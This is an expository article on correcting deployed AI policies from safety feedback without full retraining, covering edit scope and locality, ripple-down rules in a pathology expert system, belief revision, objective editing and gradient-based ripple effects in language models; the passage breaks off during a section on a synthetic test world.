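# Updating a deployed AI policy from new safety feedback without full retraining

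## What it means to update a deployed policy

In machine learning, a policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does or says. A chatbot's policy takes the conversation so far and returns a reply, and a robot's policy takes camera images and returns motor commands. A policy is deployed once people outside the development team rely on it. Updating it means changing that mapping after release without rebuilding the whole system, usually because someone has noticed harmful or mistaken behaviour.

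Developers can store a policy as a symbolic model or in the weights of a neural network. A symbolic model consists of separate, readable rules, facts or objectives that determine its behaviour. For example, a hospital program might have the rule "if potassium is above 6.0, alert the ward", and an engineer who thinks the threshold is wrong can find that line and change the number. A neural policy, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is stored in weights, which are the numbers by which each layer of the network multiplies its inputs before adding up the results. A large language model has billions of weights. It has no single line for refusing dangerous requests, because each behaviour depends on many weights that also affect other behaviours.

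Most language models in public use have frozen weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer collects feedback, then prepares, evaluates and releases a new version. Between releases, the model learns nothing from its users. An update is therefore a discrete event, and an overseer can compare the policies before and after it. Continuous learning during use would end the separation between versions.

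### How training changes the weights

Training begins from random weights. A program feeds the network an example and computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one. It then works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the loss falls, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. This is a gradient step:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)$$

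Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $\ell$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta \ell$ (the gradient) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, repeats such steps over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to train the model to predict the next token.

Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model with a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand dangerous requests paired with refusals. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources this takes by training fewer numbers. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the network uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 hold about 65,000 in total.

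In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the policy's weights to make replies with high predicted reward more likely. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

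### Why developers avoid starting again

Full retraining means training the model again from its initial weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of such a run for a language model with 32 billion weights. The team pre-trained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. Post-training followed, consisting of fine-tuning on worked examples, preference training and reinforcement learning. The whole sequence took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end graphics processors (GPUs), which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the research that produced the training recipe.

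The largest models cost far more. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

A fault found in a deployed model cannot wait for the next full retraining. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year, and they list long validation among the obstacles to more frequent fixes. Even a company with ample hardware can take weeks to replace a model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because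 the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization", and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems for part of that period, so the interval does not show exactly how long the repair took.

A third objection may be the most serious for safety work. Retraining from fresh initial weights produces a different model, which may well fix the reported fault and still make new mistakes on inputs that the old model handled correctly. The old evaluation results no longer describe the new model, so the overseers have to test everything again.

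Repeating only the later stages is a partial retraining, and it usually takes much less compute than a full one, but only when developers keep those stages short. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training accounts for 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, about 0.2 per cent. In *EngGPT2* (2026), the share is 4,000 of roughly 250,000 hours, or 1.6 per cent. In *Thomson* (2026), a stage that re-aligns a model's values took about 210 GPU-hours, while training the large model that came after it took 87,842. For Olmo 3, though, post-training took about nine of the 56 days. Part of the gap comes from different accounting. Ettinger and colleagues counted elapsed days for Olmo 3, including evaluations, cluster failures and repeated runs to find good settings, while the DeepSeek total excludes preliminary experiments. But the Olmo team then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days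 on 224 GPUs to improve the released model, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

Partial retraining also starts from weights shaped by the earlier stages of training. In its September 2026 safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Some faults are presumably easier to prevent early in training than to remove later.

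### What the feedback leaves open

Suppose a household assistant tells a user it is fine to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. Oversight feedback is any signal from people or monitors that this behaviour was wrong. The form of the signal determines how much the developer learns from it.

A reviewer who labels a reply unsafe judges one output for one input, without indicating what the assistant should have replied. A correction, in which the reviewer writes a better reply, supplies the desired output but not the reason for it. A comparison shows which of two replies the reviewer prefers, but both may be bad. Arif and colleagues discarded training pairs in which even the preferred reply failed a safety threshold. With a robot or a car, the feedback may come from a person taking over the controls. The recording then contains the person's actions and the moment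 of intervention, but the mistake may have happened several seconds earlier. Users describe problems in their own words, and some of their reports are mistaken. An automatic monitor reacts only to what its designers chose to measure. An incident investigation examines causes in the most depth, but it arrives late and covers one chain of events.

None of these signals specifies the scope of the correction, meaning the set of inputs on which it should change behaviour. The label on the bleach reply should presumably carry over to the same question in Spanish, but it does not settle whether the correction should also cover bleach and vinegar, or every pair of household chemicals. A chemistry teacher who asks why the mixture is dangerous should still get a full answer.

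Researchers who edit facts in language models met this problem early. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer it affects. If the edit is "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", then the question "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" falls inside the scope, although it shares neither the wording nor the answer. A correction about what type of ship the USS Lawrence was should not change answers about the USS Sumner, even though the questions look similar. The paper acknowledges that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous". Its method trains the editor on examples already labelled as inside or outside the scope, so whoever builds the examples still has to judge where the scope ends.

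Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that there is a more fundamental difficulty than missing labels. An input-output pair omits the source of the claim, the evidence for it and the conversation around it. Some corrections also leave several possibilities open. If a model must now treat Obama and Trudeau as compatriots, it is unclear whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. A safety correction can be just as ambiguous. A finding that an assistant "trusted the user too much" rules out one response, but many different policies would satisfy it.

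### The task and its five tests

Let $f$ be the deployed policy and $D = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\}$ the corrections, each a reported input with the behaviour the overseers wanted. Let $S$ be the intended scope, which contains every $x_i$ and normally much else. For each $x$ in $S$, let $A(x)$ be the set of acceptable outputs. The task is to find a new policy $f'$ such that

$$f'(x) \in A(x) \ \text{ for } x \in S, \qquad f'(x) = f(x) \ \text{ for } x \notin S.$$

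This adapts the definition that *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives for factual edits, which has a single correct answer in place of the set $A(x)$. A set works better here because a safe reply can be worded in many ways. The developer has $f$ and $D$ but is not given $S$ or $A$ in full and has to infer them.

The first and easiest test to pass is success on the reported case, meaning that $f'(x_i)$ must be acceptable for each correction in $D$. A lookup table that returns a fixed answer for each exact input passes this test. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) mention such tables as a common workaround in *Editable Neural Networks*, but note that they fail as soon as someone paraphrases the question or photographs the object from another angle.

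The generalisation test therefore uses inputs that lie in $S$ but not in $D$. Its difficulty depends on who picks the inputs. Researchers have often used light rephrasings. When Yao and colleagues instead asked questions that required one further step of reasoning from the new fact, no method they tried on two language models reached 60 per cent accuracy.

The second half of the formula, locality, means that behaviour outside $S$ stays the same. Yao and colleagues measure it as the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the output is unchanged. They fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, on false facts written for the purpose. The model gave the new answer in 99.9 per cent of cases and for 97.5 per cent of rephrasings, but it kept its old output on only 1 per cent of out-of-scope inputs. Locality therefore needs its own test, since checking only the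 reported cases and their paraphrases would have missed this damage. The damage occurs because in most networks the prediction for one input depends on all the weights. Sinitsin and colleagues saw a milder form of it in an image classifier with a 6.3 per cent error rate, where forcing a new label onto a single picture by plain gradient steps shifted the error rate by 3.8 percentage points on average.

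The fourth test, retention, applies when corrections arrive one after another, as they do in practice. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) treats the task as a sequence in which the editor takes the policy $f_{t-1}$ and the $t$-th mistake and produces $f_t$. Each step should preserve earlier corrections and abilities, and failure to do so is called forgetting. Perfect locality would make retention almost guaranteed, since an update that changes nothing outside its own scope cannot undo a correction elsewhere. Real updates have small effects outside their scope, and these accumulate. Where two scopes overlap, someone must also decide which correction wins; the convention in *WilKE* (2024) is that the later one does. Standard evaluations can miss forgetting because, as Yao and colleagues point out, the default procedure makes one edit, tests it and undoes it before the next. Developers of deployed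 systems check for forgetting with regression tests, which repeat old failures against the new version. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing.

The last test is whether the overseers can withdraw the update. They may need to because $S$ is uncertain and the developer may have guessed the scope wrongly. Rollback, the return to a saved earlier version, always restores the old behaviour, but it also discards every correction made since. A stricter test is whether the overseers can remove one update and keep the others. Academic benchmarks seldom test this. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still uses success on the edited case, generalisation and locality as its three core criteria.

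### Where a change can be made

A developer who has settled on a correction can put it in one of five places.

- Fine-tuning or a partial retraining can adjust all the weights of the policy.
- A weight edit changes a few chosen weights, with the aim of altering one fact or behaviour.
- A patch is a small separate component, such as a LoRA matrix or an extra neuron, that changes the model's behaviour while attached and leaves the original weights intact.
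- A guard is a separate model or set of rules that allows or refuses the policy's inputs, outputs or actions.
- Written instructions or a memory of past corrections can accompany the input, so that the same frozen policy computes its output from different text.

Where an update is made affects some of the five tests more than others. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, methods that left the original weights unchanged stayed fairly stable over a long series of edits. ROME, which rewrites a weight matrix for each fact, worked well for ten successive edits but had deteriorated by the hundredth. Updates stored outside the weights are also easier to withdraw. A developer can delete a harmful document from a memory, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. However, Yao and colleagues also found that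 corrections placed in the prompt often disturbed the answers to unrelated questions.

A symbolic model makes several of these operations easier. Its maintainers can identify the rule they changed and restore the old wording, and methods such as ripple-down rules let them limit an exception to the case that prompted it. They must still decide what else should change. Philosophers and logicians have studied this question for decades as belief revision, representing beliefs as sentences in a formal language. When a new sentence contradicts the old ones, the classical advice is to give up those that explain least, but Hase and colleagues note that there is no single accepted theory of how to choose them.

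## A medical rule base corrected by its users

Chemical pathology laboratories measure substances in blood and other samples. General practitioners may not know what to do next when they see only the results, so pathologists sometimes add an explanatory comment, but a hospital laboratory issues far more reports than its pathologists have time to annotate. In the 1980s the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney gave part of this work to an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from a specialist's knowledge. The system, GARVAN-ES1, commented on thyroid tests. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), it was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use. Its maintainers kept changing it from 1984 until at least 1989.

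Those changes turned out to be the hard part. Compton and Jansen, who examined the maintenance of GARVAN-ES1, traced the difficulty to the way experts explain themselves. A doctor asked how she reached a decision justifies it rather than reporting her reasoning, and her justification is accurate for the patient in front of her. Problems start when an engineer turns it into a general rule, which then applies to patients she did not have in mind. More interviews with the doctor do not solve this. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites Compton's experience of a system that always needed one more important change, and concludes that a rule base may never stop needing changes, even when its subject stops changing.

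Compton and Jansen proposed ripple-down rules, a method that links an expert's justification for each correction to the case that prompted it. The expert makes the correction during ordinary work, without a programmer. PEIRS (Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System), at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, was the first such system in routine use.

### One correction, step by step

Suppose a small rule base of this kind generates comments on TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid. TSH rises when the thyroid produces too little thyroid hormone.

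```
0   always                        -> no comment
1     if TSH is high              -> "suggests an underactive thyroid"   [case A]
2     otherwise, if TSH is low    -> "suggests an overactive thyroid"    [case B]
```

The program starts at rule 0, which always holds. It tries the exceptions to that rule in order until one holds, then tries the exceptions to that one, and so on. The last rule that held supplies the comment. Case A is the report that led a pathologist to write rule 1. In this example, the report is for a 54-year-old woman with high TSH who took no medication. Researchers call such a stored report a cornerstone case.

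Now a report arrives for a man with high TSH who takes thyroxine tablets because surgeons removed his thyroid. The program applies rule 1 and suggests an underactive thyroid, which doesn't help a doctor who knows the man has no thyroid. The pathologist rejects the comment and enters the right one, that the thyroxine dose may be too low. The program then displays the man's report beside case A and prompts the pathologist for a difference that justifies the new comment. The two patients differ in age, sex and medication. The program would accept any of these, but only the medication makes medical sense, so the pathologist picks it. The program attaches the new rule beneath rule 1 and stores the man's report with it as case C.

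```
1     if TSH is high                        -> "suggests an underactive thyroid"   [case A]
3       except if patient takes thyroxine   -> "thyroxine dose may be too low"     [case C]
```

The pathologist has written no code and has not had to look at rule 2. Early systems displayed a list of every difference between the two cases. Richards notes that many later systems dropped the list because it had grown too long for an expert to read.

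### What the stored cases guarantee

The new rule cannot change the answer to any stored case. Apart from rule 0, each rule $r$ has one cornerstone case $c_r$, and $r$ is the last rule that holds for it. This is true when the expert writes the rule. Suppose it is true of the whole rule base, and the expert adds an exception beneath $r$, after any existing ones. The program will consult the new exception only for inputs that $r$ used to answer. Among the stored cases, $c_r$ is the only such input, and the expert had to choose a condition that $c_r$ fails. So every stored case keeps its answer, and one comparison is enough however many rules the rule base holds.

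The same argument shows exactly where behaviour changes. Let $R$ be the set of inputs that rule $r$ answered before the update, $q$ the condition the expert chose and $y$ the new comment. Then

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } x \in R \text{ and } q(x) \text{ holds,} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Few updates to a neural policy have such a clear boundary. But the inputs that satisfy the written condition may not be exactly the ones the rule was meant to cover. For example, TSH takes weeks to fall after a patient starts thyroxine. A patient who started a few days ago still has high TSH, and the old comment was better for her. The program would now report to her doctor that the dose may be too low. No stored case prevents this, because the system stores a case only when it gets one wrong, and it had been getting cases like hers right.

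Compton, Preston and colleagues accept this limit in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. They describe the check as "not total validation" and claim only that it preserves past performance on the cornerstone cases. On the five tests, a ripple-down rule is certain to fix the reported case and to preserve earlier corrections on the inputs that prompted them. How well the rule generalises depends on the feature the expert picked.

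### Four years at St Vincent's

*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, describes the pathology department's use of PEIRS from 1991 to 1995. The system had about 200 rules before it went into routine use. After nine months it had more than 950, covering thyroid tests, arterial blood gases and some other groups of tests, and it ended with about 2,000. A staff pathologist maintained the rules as part of his normal duties. The laboratory issued roughly 500 reports a day. PEIRS commented on about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked each comment before it went out.

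According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, the project ended because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to PEIRS and receive comments back, not because of the rules.

Members of the group founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method to other laboratories. According to the company's records, one laboratory built a rule base of 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two, and Richards reports that it does not grow with the size of the rule base, even at thousands of rules. Such a short time is plausible because a pathologist who objects to a comment has usually already noticed the feature that makes it wrong. The largest rule base in use has about 16,000 rules.

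The company's customers now issue over 80 per cent of their patient-specific reports without a human check. This is an indirect sign that the comments are accurate, since laboratories that had found them unreliable would presumably have kept checking them. However, the figure comes from the company's own material, and Compton has a small shareholding in the company. The figure also depends on how much risk each laboratory accepts.

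### Repeated rules and brittle conditions

The method keeps a correction local by attaching it at one point in the tree. If the same mistake can arise at several points, the expert may have to correct it several times. Richards gives the example of a rule base in which one rule concludes "frog" for an animal that croaks and another does so for an animal that eats flies. A toad does both, so the expert has to attach an exception to each rule. Commercial versions copy the first exception to the other places automatically. Richards adds that, in experiments and simulations, chains of corrections were usually only two or three rules deep, so the repetition was only a nuisance.

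PEIRS had a worse form of the problem because its tree returned only one conclusion per report. A patient with two diseases needed a rule for that combination, and a patient with one of those diseases and a third disease needed another. Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, acknowledged both this limitation and the need to re-enter knowledge. A later version of the method returns several conclusions at once, but a new rule can then affect many stored cases, so the expert has to add conditions until none of those cases satisfies the rule. In practice, experts had a precise enough rule after seeing two or three stored cases.

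Exceptions can also turn a poor rule into an odd one. In the animal example, an expert who has seen a leopard writes that anything with black spots is a leopard. When a spotted toad turns up, the quick correction leaves a leopard defined as an animal with black spots that does not have short back legs. This definition is right for every animal seen so far, but it captures little of what makes an animal a leopard. Richards describes how an expert who would rather start again can cancel the old rule with an exception that has no conditions and returns nothing. The original leopard is then left unclassified too, so the expert has to write a better rule for it at the top of the tree.

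This also makes older rules harder to withdraw. Removing the newest exception restores the earlier policy exactly. But if the expert cancels an old rule that has since acquired exceptions, those exceptions no longer have a rule to correct, and someone has to work out which of them still matter.

A written condition can also fail on a kind of case that nobody considered. Compton and Preston's group use the example, possibly apocryphal, of a program that concludes from laboratory results that a man is pregnant, because it has no rule that only women become pregnant. They tried to make the system warn its users about such cases. For each path through the rules, the program recorded the values of every attribute in earlier cases, such as sex, age or a hormone level, and it issued a warning when a new case had a value outside those recorded. If every earlier case that reached the conclusion "pregnant"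 was a woman, the first man to reach it triggers a warning.

The first test of the idea was to rebuild 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand. The system warned of every error it made, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 per cent of cases. Larger tests used a program in place of the human expert, and the warnings caught many but not all of the errors. One weakness is that the system checks each attribute separately, so it gives no warning when a patient's age, sex and results are each ordinary but the combination is new to it.

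Human-written conditions can, however, generalise better than learned ones. IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two machine-learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four performed similarly on test addresses from the region the training data came from, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole of India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* says this was presumably because the experts knew what an address should look like.

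### Tracing the consequences

A correction to ripple-down rules changes one answer, and the expert has to notice what else should change. In many other expert systems, the conclusion of one rule becomes a premise for others, and the program runs through the rules repeatedly until it has no more conclusions to add. Compton and colleagues say ripple-down rules are easy to maintain largely because they have no such cycle. Other researchers built a version in which experts define a concept once and use it in many rules, but had trouble keeping the rule base consistent because changing one concept altered every concept defined in terms of it.

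Truth maintenance, which Jon Doyle developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s, tracks these dependencies. A truth maintenance program stores each conclusion with its justifications, meaning the premises or other conclusions from which it follows. A conclusion counts as believed as long as at least one of its justifications holds.

Suppose a hospital system holds two premises, that analyser 3 is correctly calibrated and that it measured Mr Lee's potassium at 7.1, which is dangerously high. The system concludes that his potassium is 7.1 and therefore that he needs urgent treatment. An engineer then finds that the analyser was out of calibration and withdraws the first premise. This removes the only justification for the conclusion about Mr Lee's potassium, so the system withdraws it, along with the conclusion about treatment that depended on it. If a second analyser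 had given the same result, the system would have kept both conclusions.

The program marks the conclusions as no longer believed but keeps them and their links. If it turns out that the engineer read the wrong machine's log, restoring the premise brings both conclusions back without new reasoning, and unrelated corrections made in the meantime stay in place. The program therefore passes the stricter test of withdrawal. A neural network has no comparable record of which training examples support which outputs.

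### Why logic does not choose the correction

Dependency records show which premises led to a contradiction, but someone still has to decide which to give up. In 1985 the logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. Their theory is called AGM, after their initials.

In AGM, a belief set $K$ contains a reasoner's beliefs and everything that follows from them. Expansion, $K + p$, adds a sentence $p$ along with whatever now follows. Contraction, $K \div p$, gives up enough beliefs that $p$ no longer follows. Revision, $K * p$, accepts $p$ while keeping the whole consistent. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision by means of the other two operations:

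$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept $p$, the reasoner first gives up whatever implies that $p$ is false, then adds $p$. The AGM conditions require the result to contain $p$, to be consistent unless $p$ contradicts itself, and to include only what $K$ and $p$ together imply. If $p$ is compatible with $K$, the reasoner must add it and give up nothing.

Suppose a laboratory system holds three sentences.

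1. The blood sample is fresh.
2. The analyser is calibrated.
3. If the sample is fresh and the analyser is calibrated, the potassium reading is correct.

Together the three sentences imply that the reading is correct, but a repeat test then shows that it was wrong. Giving up any one of them removes the contradiction, so there are three minimal revisions, and each would lead the staff to do something different. If the sample was old, someone should draw fresh blood. If the analyser was out of calibration, every other result from that machine is in doubt. If the third sentence is false, something else, such as a contaminated tube, can spoil a reading, and the laboratory's procedures may need to change.

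Logic permits all three revisions. A cautious program might keep only what they have in common, but it would then lose every original sentence. The AGM conditions even allow a reasoner to discard all its old beliefs whenever a new one contradicts them, so they require less than the phrase "minimal change" suggests. The usual remedy is to rank beliefs by how firmly the reasoner should hold them, using information from outside the logic. For example, a laboratory calibration certificate from that morning would be a good reason to keep the second sentence.

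Evidence can sometimes settle the choice. Menzies describes HT4, a program inspired by a form of truth maintenance that records the assumptions behind each conclusion. In one example, two advisers disagree about whether rising foreign sales increase or reduce a company's profits. HT4 sorts their arguments into two "worlds", each free of contradiction. The world in which profits rise explains all three observed outcomes, while the other explains two. A maintainer could compare corrections in the same way, by counting the reported failures each explains, though two corrections may well tie when there are few reports.

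AGM is less helpful when a correction is withdrawn. Suppose the laboratory's repeat test was itself a mistake. Contracting the belief that the reading was wrong does not restore the belief that it was right, because contraction only removes sentences. To return to the earlier state, the system needs a saved copy or a history of its changes, which a truth maintenance system routinely keeps.

### Editing an objective and planning again

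Some symbolic systems contain an explicit objective instead of rules for behaviour, and a planner computes the behaviour from that objective. An overseer can then change many decisions by editing one number in the objective.

Consider a delivery robot with three possible locations: a hospital lift, a ward and a laboratory. It starts at the lift with a blood sample. It can go through the ward and on to the laboratory, or take a longer service corridor straight there. Arriving at the laboratory earns 10 points. Entering the ward costs 1 point and taking the corridor costs 4. The planner gives each location a value $V$, the most points the robot can still earn from there:

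$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s, a) + V(s') \right]$$

Here $s$ is the current location, $a$ is a possible move, $r(s,a)$ is the number of points for that move and $s'$ is the location it leads to. The job ends at the laboratory, so the value there is 0. The robot can earn 10 points from the ward. The ward route from the lift is worth 9 points and the corridor route is worth 6, so the robot goes through the ward.

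Then nurses report that the robot keeps getting in the way of emergency trolleys. The overseers raise the penalty for entering the ward from 1 to 6 and run the planner again.

| Route from the lift | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | −1 + 10 = 9 | −6 + 10 = 4 |
| Along the service corridor | −4 + 10 = 6 | −4 + 10 = 6 |

The robot now takes the corridor. Nobody specified the new choice at the lift, and the planner derived it from the changed number for the ward. Changing the number back and planning again restores the old route exactly. A neural policy trained with the same points would store the turn towards the ward in its weights, so editing the number in the training program would not affect the policy until someone trained it further.

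If the edit had set the penalty at only 3, the ward route would still be worth 7 points and the robot would not change its behaviour. The edit can also affect the robot's other tasks. Suppose the robot also gets 5 points for bringing medicines to the ward, and none for standing still. Before the edit, this job was worth 4 points. Now it is worth −1, so the robot stays at the lift and the patients go without their medicines. The overseers presumably wanted to stop the robot from using the ward as a shortcut, but they increased the penalty for every visit.

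Replanning also requires an accurate map and a separate number for what went wrong. Language models trained with RLHF have no such number to edit, because their reward model is itself a neural network.

### When nobody can write the features

PEIRS's input came in a form that suited written rules. A report could cover up to 200 substances, though it normally held no more than 20 results, with up to five successive sets for each patient. The pathologist could write rules using simple operations such as the maximum, the average or the net change, and could express, for example, that a value had doubled since the last visit.

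Many other tasks have no comparable features. A program receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, and a pathologist could not write conditions on single pixels that pick out a tumour. Conversation data has no column that records whether the user is joking or intends harm. Developers can approximate such features with regular expressions, which match patterns of characters. They can also write the rule in ordinary language and have a neural model interpret it, but then the meaning of the condition again depends on weights that nobody can read.

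Experts also have skills they cannot put into words. Richards describes a project that used ripple-down rules to fly a simulated aircraft. Much of the pilot's knowledge was unconscious, so it did not come out in interviews. Letting the operator judge recorded situations helped, and the researchers added a program that learned more rules from the flight log.

A symbolic layer can still correct a system that is not symbolic. *Paul Compton's home page* describes using ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another program, which may have been built by machine learning. The program's answer stands unless a rule overrides it, and an expert adds a rule whenever the program makes an error. Researchers have applied this to detecting duplicate invoices and assessing credit risk. In these tasks the inputs are named fields, such as an amount, a date or an income, and an expert can point to the one that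 makes the answer wrong.

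## One fact changed in a neural network and compared with an ideal reasoner

An exception to a ripple-down rule changes the answer only for inputs that meet its written condition. A gradient step has no such condition, but a short calculation shows which other outputs it changes and roughly by how much.

### How one gradient step reaches other inputs

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be a score that a network with weights $\theta$ computes for an input $x$. Users have reported that this score is too high, and the developers take one gradient step on the loss $\ell$ for $x$. The loss depends on the weights only through the score, so the chain rule gives the change in the weights as

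$$\theta' - \theta = -\alpha \, \ell'(f_\theta(x)) \, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x).$$

For any other input $x'$, a small change in the weights alters the score by about the inner product of that change with the gradient of $f_\theta(x')$:

$$f_{\theta'}(x') - f_\theta(x') \approx -\alpha \, \ell'(f_\theta(x)) \; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x').$$

The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the reported input, both lists are the same gradient, so the inner product is never negative and a small enough step moves the score in the right direction. For $x'$, the inner product is large when the two scores depend strongly on the same weights in the same direction, and zero when the gradients are at right angles. The approximation omits terms that grow with the square of the step size.

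A toy assistant has two weights, currently (2, 0). Its first input feature is 1 if a message mentions bleach, and its second is 1 if the message asks about mixing. The assistant decides how much practical detail to give by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results to get a score. A question about mixing bleach with ammonia has features (1, 1) and scores 2, but the overseers want 0. In a linear model like this, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input, so with a suitable step size the correction subtracts (1, 1) from the weights, leaving (1, −1).

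| Question | Features | Score before | After the gradient step | After a rule exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing bleach with ammonia | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Storing bleach safely | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The storage question shares a feature with the reported question, so its answer loses half its detail, which nobody asked for. Weights of (2, −2) would have fixed the fault without changing the storage score. The developers could have reached those weights by adding the storage question to the training data with its old score, but only if they had known it needed protecting.

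A language model has a score for every possible next token, so the inner product becomes a table of inner products, called the neural tangent kernel. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a version of the formula to study how safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. The first-order account works best when the kernel hardly changes during training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) and found that fine-tuning often behaved this way when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. The first-order account is a useful but inexact guide to fine-tuning.

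The kernel is also symmetric, as *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) points out. If training on one input strongly affects another, training on the other strongly affects the first. But logical consequence often holds in only one direction, so gradient similarity is a poor substitute for inference. For example, someone who learns that a woman is a striker can infer that she probably plays football, but someone who learns that she plays football can't infer her position.

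### Related facts and similar gradients

Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for the other facts that should change after an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of moving Rome from Italy to France, which would also change the Colosseum's country and the city's language. Adding a sibling to the singer Prince's family would change far fewer facts.

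In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether gradients predict which related answers change when a fact is edited. They edited facts in two language models, the larger with seven billion weights, and measured the angle between the gradient of each edited fact and the gradient of each related fact. The more similar the gradients were, the better the related answer updated, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

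The models failed when the gradients of two sentences didn't reflect how the sentences were logically related. After an edit to make the models say that Leonardo DiCaprio was a Syrian citizen, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The two sentences have very similar gradients although they make opposite claims. When the researchers edited a bilingual model in one language and tested it in the other, the gradients were almost unrelated, and the correction mostly failed to carry over. For a safety team, this would mean that a fault fixed in English was still present in Chinese.

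Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation with gradient similarity for facts that should have stayed the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared five editing methods and, using a different measure of closeness, found more unwanted changes where such facts lie close to the edit inside the altered layer. The evidence in both papers is correlational and does not establish cause.

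Some of the spread does not follow logically from the changed fact. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), researchers trained a model on the false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. The number 79 then turned up in its answers about how fast mammals run, how far they travel and how much DNA they have. A larger study of 1,320 texts, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), found that the probability a model gave to a text's keywords before training predicted how much they would leak into unrelated answers. Two changes to the training procedure reduced this leakage by 50 to 95 per cent.

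### A synthetic world with a known right answer

The ripple effects of a new fact are hard to grade in the real world because people disagree about what follows from it, so Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database, and linked ten kinds of fact in five pairs. In this world, for instance, a person's school affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship.

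The team generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from 100,000 facts. Each fact appeared in about ten simple sentences, a minority of which could be wrong. Other sentences labelled a statement true or false, or joined statements with "and", "or" and "not". The team then trained a transformer with 83 million weights, the type of network used in most language models, from scratch on this text. It memorised over 90 per cent of the facts.

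The ideal reasoner was a Bayesian model, which holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them by counting evidence. To find a person's likely occupation $o$, it considers every school $u$ the person might have attended:

$$p(o) = \sum_u p(o \mid u)\, p(u).$$

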